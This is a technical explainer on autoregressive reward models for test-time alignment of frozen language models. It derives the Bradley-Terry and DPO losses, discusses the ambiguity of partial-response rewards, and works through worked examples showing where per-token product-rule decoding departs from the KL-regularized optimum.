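# Autoregressive reward models trained separately for each preference dimension

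## Steering a frozen language model with a learned reward

An autoregressive reward model (ARM) is a language model, usually a small one, whose token probabilities act as a reward for the text of a larger base model. The base model's weights never change. As the base model generates text, the ARM makes some next tokens more likely and others less, which steers the text toward an attribute that people care about, such as helpfulness, harmlessness or humor. Each attribute has its own preference labels. A developer can train one ARM per attribute and let the user choose how strongly each one influences the text at generation time. *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) proposed this design, which belongs to test-time alignment, the family of methods that adjust a model's output during generation instead of retraining the model.

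A reward in this form is useful because language models generate text one token at a time, which causes the standard way of teaching them preferences to fail at one point.

### Token probabilities and response probabilities

A language model takes in a text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. To write a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, a program picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats until the model produces a special end-of-sequence token. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

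$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. If a three-token response has token probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, its probability is $0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.09$. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the log-probability of a complete text has one term per token. ARMs rely on this decomposition.

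### From preference pairs to a reward

The raw material is a set of preference pairs. A labeler sees a prompt with two responses and marks the better one, so that each pair has a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$. To get a number out of such choices, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

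$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equivalently, each response's chance of winning is proportional to the exponential of its reward. A gap of zero makes the choice a coin flip, a gap of 1 makes it 73% to 27%, and a gap of 2 makes it 88% to 12%. Training a reward model means making the labelers' recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss:

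$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The loss depends only on differences between the rewards of responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of those rewards doesn't change it. The loss also uses only the rewards of complete responses.

The usual reward model, called a trajectory-level reward model, is a language model with a linear layer on top that returns a single number for the whole text. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, trained one on HH-RLHF, a public dataset with 112,000 training pairs that crowd workers judged for helpfulness and harmlessness. It agreed with the labelers on 74.58% of the validation pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

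### Trading reward against the base model

With a reward of that quality, maximizing it outright would be a mistake. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons. A reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it learned from, and unchecked maximization tends to collapse the output onto a few high-scoring answers. The standard remedy is a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

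$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the base model. The solution has a closed form, the KL-regularized optimum:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

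The steered model's probability for a response is the base model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/$\beta$), then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. Suppose a base model can answer a dangerous request in only two ways, complying with probability 0.8 or refusing with probability 0.2, and a harmlessness reward scores compliance 0 and refusal 1. The probability of refusal rises to 40% at $\beta = 1$, 65% at $\beta = 0.5$, and 97% at $\beta = 0.2$. A response with zero probability under the base model stays at zero, whatever its reward.

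The catch is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, gets round this by solving the closed form for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy of the model before preference training. Since $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, it cancels in the difference between two rewards. Putting this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss, with a trainable model $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, and grouping the terms by model gives the DPO loss:

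$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)} \log \sigma\!\Big(\beta\Big[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\Big]\Big)$$

Each DPO training step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, and makes the largest updates for pairs that the model currently ranks incorrectly. DPO needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning, but it changes the weights of the model that will write the text. Changing the behavior of a 70-billion-parameter model therefore requires training 70 billion parameters (or an adapter on top of them), and training again for a different balance between helpfulness and harmlessness.

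### Text comes one token at a time

The closed form seems to offer a cheaper option: leave the base model frozen and apply the factor exp(reward/β) during generation. The difficulty is that the formula gives probabilities for whole responses, while the program has to choose a single token. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, write the exact next-token probability as a ratio of two sums. The numerator runs over all complete responses that begin with the text so far plus the candidate token, and the denominator over all those that begin with the text so far. Both grow exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 100 tokens still to write, the numerator has around $10^{450}$ terms. (Readers who go to that paper should know that its $\beta$ is the inverse of the one used in DPO and GenARM, so there a larger $\beta$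 means stronger steering.)

The cheapest way out is to run the trajectory-level reward model on the unfinished text anyway. This is what ARGS (Alignment as Reward-Guided Search) does. At each step it takes the $k$ tokens that the base model finds most likely, appends each one to the text so far, and computes the reward of each extended text. A candidate $v$ then gets the score

$$s(v) = \mathrm{LM}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) + w \cdot r(x, [y_{<t}, v])$$

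where $\mathrm{LM}$ is the base model's own output for the token and $w$ is the weight of the reward. The greedy version picks the candidate with the highest score, and a stochastic version samples among the $k$ candidates in proportion to the exponential of the score. Every token therefore costs one pass of the base model and $k$ evaluations of the reward model; for their main results Khanov and colleagues used $k = 10$ and $w = 1.5$. In their tests the average reward rose with $w$ up to a point and then fell, perhaps, they suggest, because a large weight favors short-term reward over the coherence of the whole. ARGS remains a common baseline: *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) still runs it, with $k = 25$ and smaller weights.

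The stochastic version has the same form as the KL-regularized optimum, except that it uses the reward of the unfinished text in place of the reward of the finished one. Whether this substitution is valid depends on what the reward model's output means for an unfinished response.

### What a reward model returns for half a response

Rashid and colleagues proved that a reward model that minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss on complete responses may assign arbitrary values to partial ones. Their proof treats the reward of a text as the sum of the rewards for its tokens. Training fixes the total for each complete response, but there are many more token rewards than totals, so infinitely many ways of dividing the totals among tokens fit the data equally well.

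In their example, the reward model assigns the whole reward to the last token and zero to every earlier one. The totals are exactly right, so the loss is as low as it can be. But when this model guides generation, all candidates receive the same bonus at every step before the last, so the sampling probabilities match the base model's and the guidance can affect only the final token.

The theorem concerns what the loss permits. An actual reward model is a single network that starts from a pretrained language model, and its output on a cut-off text depends on how it generalizes, which has to be measured. Rashid and colleagues checked this on 40 pairs of human-written summaries. They cut ten pairs at 25% of their length, ten at 50% and ten at 75%, and left ten whole. Two people picked the more promising text in each pair. The reward model agreed with them 80% of the time on whole summaries,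 and 50%, 43% and 50% on the cut ones. The drop is large, but ten pairs per length is very little data.

*From Outcomes to Processes* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared the openings of preferred and rejected responses in HH-RLHF. Reward models scored the preferred response's opening higher in only 57% of pairs at 5 tokens and 60% at 50 tokens, where guessing would give 50%. Some of that shortfall is not due to scoring errors, since two responses can begin almost alike and the better one may become better only later. *TreeBoN* (2024), which uses a tree search that scores responses a third of the way through, found little correlation between the partial reward and the final one.

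*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that "arbitrary" is too strong a word for how its reward model scored partial responses. It generated responses of up to 128 tokens in blocks of 32, on 50 HH-RLHF prompts, and compared the reward after each block with the final reward. The correlation was 0.51 after the first block and 0.97 after the third. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because by the third block the reward model has up to three quarters of the response to score. Rewards also varied most between alternative first blocks, with the variance falling by nearly 46% at the second block and by over 75% at the fourth. The partial reward therefore predicts the final reward least well at the first block, where the choice makes the most difference. ARGS has a harder task than ranking 32-token blocks, since its candidates differ by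 a single token.

### Finishing the response for every candidate

*Transfer Q* (Chakraborty, Ghosal et al., 2024) avoids scoring unfinished text but takes more computation. It evaluates a candidate token by the reward that the finished response can be expected to get if that token comes next. To estimate this reward, it takes the top $k$ candidates, has a language model complete the response after each one, and scores the completed texts with the trajectory-level reward model, which was trained to score complete responses. The probability of a candidate is then proportional to its original probability times the exponential of the estimated reward divided by a constant.

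The quality of the estimate depends on which model writes the completions. Completions from a base model show how the response would turn out without further steering, which understates what good steering could still achieve. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore use an already aligned model, for instance one trained with DPO, and take the candidates and their original probabilities from it too. If that model was trained on a different reward, they reweight the completions to correct for the mismatch. The method assumes that a suitably aligned model already exists, which is awkward for a developer who wants to steer an untouched model toward a new attribute.

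The method also requires a lot of computation. Generating a 128-token response with ten candidates per step, and completing the response for each candidate, takes roughly 80,000 tokens. Xu and colleagues ran the method as a baseline and found that the actual implementation stops each completion after 20 new tokens to save time, so the reward model again scores partial text.

One can also train a prefix value function, a separate model that predicts the final reward from an unfinished response. This removes the need for completions at generation time but adds a training stage. Rashid and colleagues point out that controlled decoding, one version of this approach, trains the value function on completions from a particular base model, so a new base model requires new completions.

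### A reward that is already divided into tokens

Xu and colleagues posted their alternative in October 2024 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They define the reward of a complete response as its log-probability under a second, trainable language model, the autoregressive reward model (ARM), which they train on preference pairs with the standard Bradley-Terry loss. They prove that, at the level of whole responses, this restricted form of reward can reach every outcome that an unrestricted reward could. It also gives each token its own reward. To generate a token, the system runs each model once, multiplies the base model's probabilities by the ARM's probabilities raised to the power $1/\beta$, and renormalizes. Unlike DPO, the training involves no reference model, so a developer can pair the same ARM with different base models, including much larger ones.

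Training a separate ARM for each attribute is useful because attributes can conflict. Xu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to post a tweet that looks as if it came from the president. A model trained with DPO on helpfulness labels recommends using the president's real profile photo and a tool for making such tweets. One trained on harmlessness labels refuses and warns about terms of service. With equal weights on a helpfulness ARM and a harmlessness ARM, the base model advises against impersonation and suggests a parody account instead. This is one chosen example, but it shows that people want a balance between two extremes, and different users will want different balances. Training a full model for every possible balance is impractical. With separate ARMs, the developer trains once per attribute, and the user can change the balance for each request by adjusting a set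 of exponents. Adding an attribute requires one more small model and its own labels.

*Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) keeps a separate ARM for each objective and changes only how the ARMs jointly steer the base model. In *UniARM*, Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) criticize the separation itself, arguing that running several ARMs at once makes generation take more computation and that ARMs trained separately may steer the text in conflicting directions.

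## Writing a reward as log-probabilities, and what that can express

Xu and colleagues set a token's reward to the logarithm of the probability that the ARM gives it, and add these up over the response:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_t \log \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \log \pi_r(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_r$ is the ARM's own distribution, separate from the base model's. *UniARM* (Xie and colleagues) keeps this definition, and *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to models that answer questions about images.

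The definition looks restrictive. A probability is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most 0, and no response can earn a positive reward. The probabilities of all complete responses to a prompt also sum to 1 (provided that the ARM always stops eventually), which means that the rewards must satisfy

$$\sum_y \exp r(x,y) = 1$$

A trajectory-level reward model can give every response a score of 5, or raise one response's score without changing the others. An ARM can do neither, because its scores are log-probabilities, and raising the probability of one response lowers the probability of others.

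### Every reward has an equivalent log-probability

The restriction does not reduce what the reward can express about whole responses, because neither the labels nor the KL-regularized optimum depends on the absolute level of the reward. Two rewards are equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + f(x)$. Rafailov and colleagues proved that equivalent rewards produce the same preferences and the same optimum. In the Bradley-Terry model, $f(x)$ cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. In the KL-regularized optimum, it multiplies both $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and the normalizer $Z(x)$ by $e^{f(x)/\beta}$, and the two factors cancel. A developer therefore needs only one reward from each class of equivalent rewards.

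Theorem 3 of Xu and colleagues states that every class contains a reward of the form $\log \pi_r(y \mid x)$. To prove it, take any reward $r$ and divide its exponential by the total over all responses $z$:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp r(x,y)}{\sum_z \exp r(x,z)}$$

These values are positive and sum to 1, so $\pi_r$ is a valid distribution over responses. Its logarithm is

$$\log \pi_r(y \mid x) = r(x,y) - \log \sum_z \exp r(x,z)$$

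The subtracted term covers all responses, so it depends only on the prompt. Therefore $\log \pi_r$ is equivalent to $r$, which completes the proof. The chain rule of probability then splits $\pi_r(y \mid x)$ into next-token probabilities, the form an ARM needs.

Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, each two tokens long, and the exponentials of their rewards are 1, 9, 4 and 4, which add up to 18.

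| Response | $\exp r$ | $r$ | $\pi_r$ | $\log \pi_r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A A | 1 | 0.000 | 1/18 | −2.890 |
| A B | 9 | 2.197 | 9/18 | −0.693 |
| B A | 4 | 1.386 | 4/18 | −1.504 |
| B B | 4 | 1.386 | 4/18 | −1.504 |

Every reward has dropped by log 18, or 2.890, but a labeler still prefers AB to AA with probability 9/10 and AB to BA with probability 9/13. If a base model gives the four responses probabilities of 40%, 10%, 30% and 20%, the KL-regularized optimum at $\beta = 1$ is 12%, 27%, 36% and 24% with either version of the reward.

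Each class contains only one such reward. If $\log \pi_1$ and $\log \pi_2$ are equivalent, then $\pi_2(y \mid x) = \pi_1(y \mid x)\, e^{f(x)}$. Summing both sides over all responses gives $1 = e^{f(x)}$, so $f(x) = 0$ and the two distributions are the same.

In training, Xu and colleagues multiply the log-probabilities by a constant, the training scale $\beta_r$, so they also need the result for $\beta_r \log \pi_r$. The same steps work for any $\beta_r > 0$ with

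$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta_r\big)}{\sum_z \exp\big(r(x,z)/\beta_r\big)}$$

and the uniqueness argument is unchanged except that $e^{f(x)/\beta_r}$ replaces $e^{f(x)}$. At $\beta_r = 2$ the four exponentials become 1, 3, 2 and 2, and the probabilities 1/8, 3/8, 2/8 and 2/8. The distribution is flatter, but the reward gap between AB and AA is 2 log 3, which equals log 9 as before. *Universal Reasoner* (2025) proves the existence part again for a small module that steers frozen models toward better reasoning. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, prove both parts for a form of reinforcement learning that comes up again below.

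### One possible reward for each token

Uniqueness matters most for unfinished text. For the reward models that Rashid and colleagues analyzed, many divisions of a response's total among its tokens fit the labels equally well. With an ARM, the distribution over whole responses leaves only one division. The probability that a response opens with A is the sum over the responses that begin with A, so 1/18 + 9/18 = 10/18. After A, the second token is A with probability 1/10 and B with probability 9/10. The response AB therefore earns log(10/18) = −0.588 for its first token and log(9/10) = −0.105 for its second, and these add up to the −0.693 in the table. In general, at $\beta_r = 1$,

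$$\pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{\sum_{y' \text{ beginning with } y_{\le t}} \exp r(x,y')}{\sum_{y' \text{ beginning with } y_{<t}} \exp r(x,y')}$$

so an ideal token reward takes account of every way in which the response could go on.

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes the freedom that an unrestricted token reward has. For any function $\Phi$ of the unfinished text, one can add to each token's reward the value of $\Phi$ after the token minus its value before. Over a complete response these additions cancel except at the two ends, so the partial scores can change completely while preferences between responses to the same prompt stay the same. An ARM lacks this freedom because the exponentials of its token rewards must sum to 1 at every step, and moving reward from a later token to an earlier one would violate that constraint.

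But the division is unique only for a given $\beta_r$. In the example, an ideal ARM with $\beta_r = 1$ gives A a probability of 56% as the first token. At $\beta_r = 2$ the probability is 4/8, which means no guidance on the first token, and at $\beta_r = 0.5$ it is 82/114, or 72%. All three ARMs give the same preference between any two complete responses, so no amount of preference data could distinguish them. They differ in how they score an opening that leads to one very good and one bad response, compared with an opening that leads to two decent ones. Choosing $\beta_r$ is therefore partly a decision about what makes an opening promising. A small $\beta_r$ favors the opening with the best single continuation, while a large one comes closer to comparing averages.

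### Limits of the theorem

The proof divides by a sum over all responses, which must be finite. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) defines a language model's complete sequences as all finite strings of tokens that end with the end-of-sequence token and contain it nowhere else, so there are infinitely many. If each has a reward of 0, the sum is infinite and no $\pi_r$ exists. DPO avoids this problem for any reward with an upper bound, because its sum weights each response by the reference model's probability. Without those weights, each extra token multiplies the number of responses by the vocabulary size, say 32,000, and at $\beta_r = 1$ the reward would have to fall by more than 10.4 per token to keep the sum finite.

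A cap on length makes the sum finite, but the resulting ARM can behave strangely. Suppose all responses are equally good on some attribute and the cap is 128 tokens. The exact ARM gives every complete response the same probability. Since almost all possible responses have the maximum length, it stops before the last permitted position only about once in 32,000 responses. Its total rewards are correct, but its token rewards discourage stopping very strongly. A trained ARM starts from a pretrained language model and will not end up there, but the example shows that the theoretically ideal ARM is not necessarily the one to steer with.

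The theorem also allows $\pi_r$ to be any distribution, but a small network can represent only some of them. The ideal token probability contains a sum over all continuations, which the network has to approximate in a single pass. *Beyond Autoregression* (2024) cites a 2021 result by Lin and colleagues that some next-token probabilities require super-polynomial computation and are NP-hard even to approximate. If the reward is for solving a logic puzzle, for example, a trajectory-level reward model only has to check the finished solution, which can be easy. An exact ARM's first-token probabilities have to reflect how the valid solutions are distributed over the possible openings, which amounts to counting them. A trajectory-level reward model may therefore capture a reward that an ARM with the same number of parameters cannot. This is probably a minor problem for politeness or humor, which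 depend heavily on wording, but a serious one for correctness.

Finite data cause a more common problem. In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) study the same kind of loss in robot control and give an example with three actions. The data compare only the first two, and each wins half the time. The probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0 minimize the loss, but so do 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, which put most of the weight on an action that nobody judged. If one action wins every comparison, the loss keeps falling as the gap in log-probability grows, and the implied reward becomes infinite.

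For an ARM, the same gap in the data brings back the ambiguity about partial scores. Suppose the labels compare only AB with BA, and AB wins 9 times out of 13. To fit these labels, an ARM with $\beta_r = 1$ must make $\pi_r(\text{AB})$ 9/4 times $\pi_r(\text{BA})$. It can give the first token A a probability of 1/2 and put the whole difference on the second token, with 0.9 for B after A and 0.4 for A after B. It can also give the first token A a probability of 9/13 and each second token a probability of 1/2. The loss is the same, but the first ARM gives no guidance at the start of a response, while the second gives all of its guidance there. Only further comparisons that link these responses to the others could distinguish the two ARMs.

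Hejna and colleagues add a regularizer that multiplies the rejected sequence's summed log-probability by a factor below 1, so that among solutions with equal loss, training favors the one that gives the observed sequences more probability. The loss of Xu and colleagues has no such term, so in practice, which solution training reaches depends on the pretrained model the ARM starts from and how it generalizes from many prompts. Xu and colleagues show the token rewards a harmlessness ARM gives to two answers to a question about dealing with people who disagree. "Respect" and "kind" get high rewards, while "ignore" and "cruel" get low ones. This is encouraging, but it is only one prompt, and it shows sensible word-level associations rather than accurate estimates of how a response will turn out.

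Finally, the theorem applies only to distributions over whole responses. Multiplying next-token probabilities during generation generally does not reproduce the KL-regularized optimum.

### The loss is DPO without a reference model

Putting the ARM's reward into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ARM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)} \log \sigma\big(\beta_r \log \pi_r(y_w \mid x) - \beta_r \log \pi_r(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

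This is the DPO loss with the reference model's probability replaced by a constant, which cancels. *Reward Auditor* (2025), a method for testing reward models, makes the same substitution by setting $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to 1 when it scores text with a DPO-trained model whose reference model is unavailable.

Chen and colleagues use this independence from the base model to guide LLaVA models of 7 and 13 billion parameters with a reward model built on the 1.5-billion-parameter TinyLLaVA. Training the reward model took 0.4 hours, compared with about 7 hours for two methods that apply DPO to the 7-billion model itself. The loss does not depend on the base model, but the training data can. In their procedure, the target model generates both responses in every preference pair, so the ARM still learns from one particular model's outputs.

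Unlike DPO, an ARM has no reference model to offset the probabilities it starts with. DPO usually starts training with $\pi_\theta$ equal to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so both responses have a reward of zero and every pair starts at 50%. An ARM that starts from a pretrained language model already gives higher rewards to text that is likely under that model. It favors short text in particular, because every additional token adds another negative number to the sum. If two responses of 50 and 100 tokens both have an average log-probability of −1 per token, the untrained ARM gives the shorter one a 92% chance of being preferred at $\beta_r = 0.05$, the value that Xu and colleagues used on HH-RLHF. *SimPO* (2024), a method for fine-tuning a model without a reference, identifies this length bias as a reason not to use the summed log-probability, because when the preferred response is longer, training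 has to inflate the probabilities of long text to get the order right.

SimPO's remedy is to divide by the number of tokens. An ARM that did the same would lose what makes it useful, because each token's reward would depend on the length of the finished response, which is unknown during generation, and the expressiveness proof would no longer apply. Çağatan and Akgün, who derive the reference-free loss from first principles, treat length normalization as an empirical fix outside the derivation. They also found SimPO easy to overtrain. With a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and a learning rate that works for DPO, every SimPO run on a summarization dataset degraded, while a lower rate gave good results.

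*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) compared the unnormalized loss, which ARMs use, with DPO by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with each. At the settings that produced the best text, the reference-free model's log-probability ranked 69.7% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 75.1% for DPO's log-ratio. The reference-free model scored 12.84 on AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following benchmark, compared with 16.25 for DPO and 7.57 before fine-tuning. Its answers were about twice as long as DPO's. It gave the end-of-sequence token more extreme probabilities than DPO did, but those probabilities separated good from bad responses less well.

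The benchmark score has little bearing on ARMs, because the base model generates the text. The ranking accuracy is more relevant, although the experiment used settings chosen for text quality rather than ranking. The problem with the end-of-sequence token could apply directly to ARMs, since an ARM steers that token like any other, so it is worth comparing response lengths with and without the ARM.

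### The token reward as an advantage

Xu and colleagues offer a second interpretation of $\log \pi_r$, which comes from reinforcement learning. Treat the text so far as a state and the next token as an action. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the objective is the expected reward plus a bonus for randomness:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \alpha\, \mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

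where $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the distribution over responses and $\alpha$ is the price of predictability. The value $V$ of an unfinished text is the most that one can still achieve from there, bonus included, and works out to $\alpha \log \sum \exp(r/\alpha)$ over all completions. The advantage of a token is how much the achievable total changes when one commits to that token. In the example with $\alpha = 1$, the value is log 18 = 2.890 at the start and log 10 = 2.303 after A, so the advantage of A is −0.588, exactly the token reward that the chain rule gave. Hejna and colleagues use the general identity, due to Ziebart (2010), that the advantage under the optimal policy $\pi^*$ equals $\alpha \log \pi^*$. It also explains why the rewards are never positive: committing to a token gives up the other options, and so can only reduce what is achievable.

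Hejna and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, this kind of loss recovers the optimal advantage if people judge by regret, that is, by how far each choice falls short of the best available. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) reviews evidence for that assumption, including that it fits a dataset of human preferences better than the usual assumption that people add up rewards. The choice between these assumptions hardly matters for ARMs, because both lead to the same loss when labelers compare complete responses to the same prompt. The advantages of each response's tokens add up to its total reward minus the value of the prompt, which is the same for both responses and so cancels. The losses would differ if labelers compared fragments that begin from different texts.

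On this reading, an ideal token reward does look ahead to the end of the response. But the problem it solves contains only a reward and an entropy bonus, with no base model. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) shows that a base model can be included as the reference model by adding its log-probability to each token's scaled reward, which turns the entropy bonus into a KL penalty. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues prove that DPO's log-ratio is the advantage in the problem with the reference model. An ARM's log-probability is the advantage in a problem where all strings of tokens, including gibberish, start out equally likely and the ARM itself would write the rest of the response. In use, a different model helps write the rest, and it may be very unlikely to produce the continuations that made an opening look promising. Because training leaves out the base model, the ARM's token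 rewards are generally not exact for any model it steers.

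## What sampling one token at a time leaves out

Xu and colleagues claim that an ARM can guide a frozen model toward any distribution that a trajectory-level reward model could reach. Their theorem proves this only for whole responses, for which the KL-regularized optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, \pi_r(y \mid x)^{1/\beta}$$

Since no program can compute $Z(x)$, Xu and colleagues borrow a rule from earlier work on decoding from several language models at once, and apply the same multiplication to each next token:

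$$\tilde\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\, \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{1/\beta}$$

This is the product rule. It resembles the formula for the optimum split into tokens, but it normalizes at every token, dividing by a total over the vocabulary, whereas the optimum normalizes once, dividing by a total over all responses.

### The exact next-token probability

The difference between the two comes down to one term, which follows from the definition of conditional probability. To get the optimum's probability for an opening $y_{\le t}$, add up $\pi^*$ over all responses that begin with it. Every term in this sum contains the same factors for the tokens up to $t$, so they come out in front, and only the continuations $y_{>t}$ remain inside the sum. Dividing by the probability of the shorter opening $y_{<t}$ gives

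$$\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\, \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{1/\beta}\, \Lambda(x, y_{\le t})$$

$$\Lambda(x, y_{\le t}) = \sum_{y_{>t}} \pi_{\text{base}}(y_{>t} \mid x, y_{\le t})\, \pi_r(y_{>t} \mid x, y_{\le t})^{1/\beta}$$

The product rule leaves out the lookahead factor $\Lambda$, which is the average of $\pi_r^{1/\beta}$ over continuations sampled from the base model. At $\beta = 1$, it is the probability that the base model and the ARM, sampled independently from this point, would produce exactly the same continuation. It is never above 1, and it equals 1 for the end-of-sequence token because nothing follows that token.

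If $\Lambda$ is the same for every candidate token, it cancels in the normalization and the product rule is exact. This happens, for example, at the last token of a fixed-length response. Otherwise, the product rule's odds between two candidates are off by the ratio of their lookahead factors.

Blondel, Sander and colleagues prove the general result behind this formula in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (2025). (In their paper "ARM" means any autoregressive model.) The exact score of a next token is its immediate reward plus the logarithm of a sum over all possible futures. If the immediate reward includes the base model's log-probability, the second term is $\log \Lambda$. They also show that scores for whole sequences and scores for next tokens correspond one to one. Converting next-token scores to immediate rewards takes time proportional to the length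 of the text, but the reverse takes time exponential in that length.

### A case where the product rule steers the wrong way

Suppose four two-token responses have the same rewards as in the earlier example, so that $\exp r$ is 1, 9, 4 and 4, and $\beta = 1$. The base model starts with A or B, each with probability 0.5. After A, it writes c with probability 0.9 and d with probability 0.1. After B, it writes c or d with probability 0.5 each.

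| Response | Base model | $\exp r$ | Optimum | Product rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A c | 0.45 | 1 | 0.155 | 0.278 |
| A d | 0.05 | 9 | 0.155 | 0.278 |
| B c | 0.25 | 4 | 0.345 | 0.222 |
| B d | 0.25 | 4 | 0.345 | 0.222 |

Multiplying the second column by the third gives 0.45, 0.45, 1 and 1, and dividing these by their total of 2.9 gives the optimum's probabilities. The optimum starts with A with probability 0.9/2.9, or 0.31. The ARM that represents these rewards gives A a first-token probability of 10/18. Since the base model gives A and B equal probability, the product rule also picks A with probability 10/18, or 0.56.

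The ARM favors A because of the excellent response Ad, but the base model rarely writes d after A. The lookahead factor accounts for this. It is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 after A and 0.5 after B. Multiplying 10/18 by 0.18 and 8/18 by 0.5 gives 0.100 and 0.222, so A's share of the total is 0.31, the correct value.

For example, suppose the attribute is harmlessness and the prompt asks for something risky. A is "Sure", which could open a careful answer that points to a safe alternative, but this base model nearly always follows it with the risky instructions. B is an opening that leads to a decent answer however the model continues. The ARM's token reward for "Sure" treats the careful answer as if the base model were as likely to write it as any other.

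The product rule here raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.56, while the optimum lowers it to 0.31. Weaker steering makes the error smaller, but the product rule still moves A in the wrong direction. At $\beta = 10$ it gives A a probability of 0.51, while the optimum gives 0.47. At $\beta = 1$ the product rule is also worse on both parts of the objective. Its expected reward is 1.23, against 1.30 for the optimum, and its KL divergence from the base model is 0.29, against 0.23. Subtracting the divergence from the reward gives 0.94 for the product rule, 1.06 for the optimum and 0.80 for the unsteered base model. The product rule therefore achieves about half of the possible improvement.

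### Representable, learned and transferable

The formula above supports the claim that an ARM can guide a base model to any KL-regularized optimum only in the sense that a suitable ARM exists. It does not show that preference training finds that ARM, or that one ARM works for many base models.

**Representable.** Some ARM does make the product rule exact. For a given base model and optimum, let the ARM's next-token probabilities at every step satisfy

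$$\pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto \left(\frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)^{\beta}$$

Raising this to the power $1/\beta$ and multiplying by the base model's probability gives $\pi^*$. In the example, this ARM gives A a probability of 0.31 instead of 0.56, and its probabilities for the second token don't change. In principle, a large enough network can represent such an ARM, since Blondel and colleagues show that a transformer can approximate the exact next-token scores arbitrarily closely, although the result they rely on needs an embedding dimension that grows with the vocabulary. They also show that the KL divergence from the optimum is at most twice the maximum length times the largest error in any token's score.

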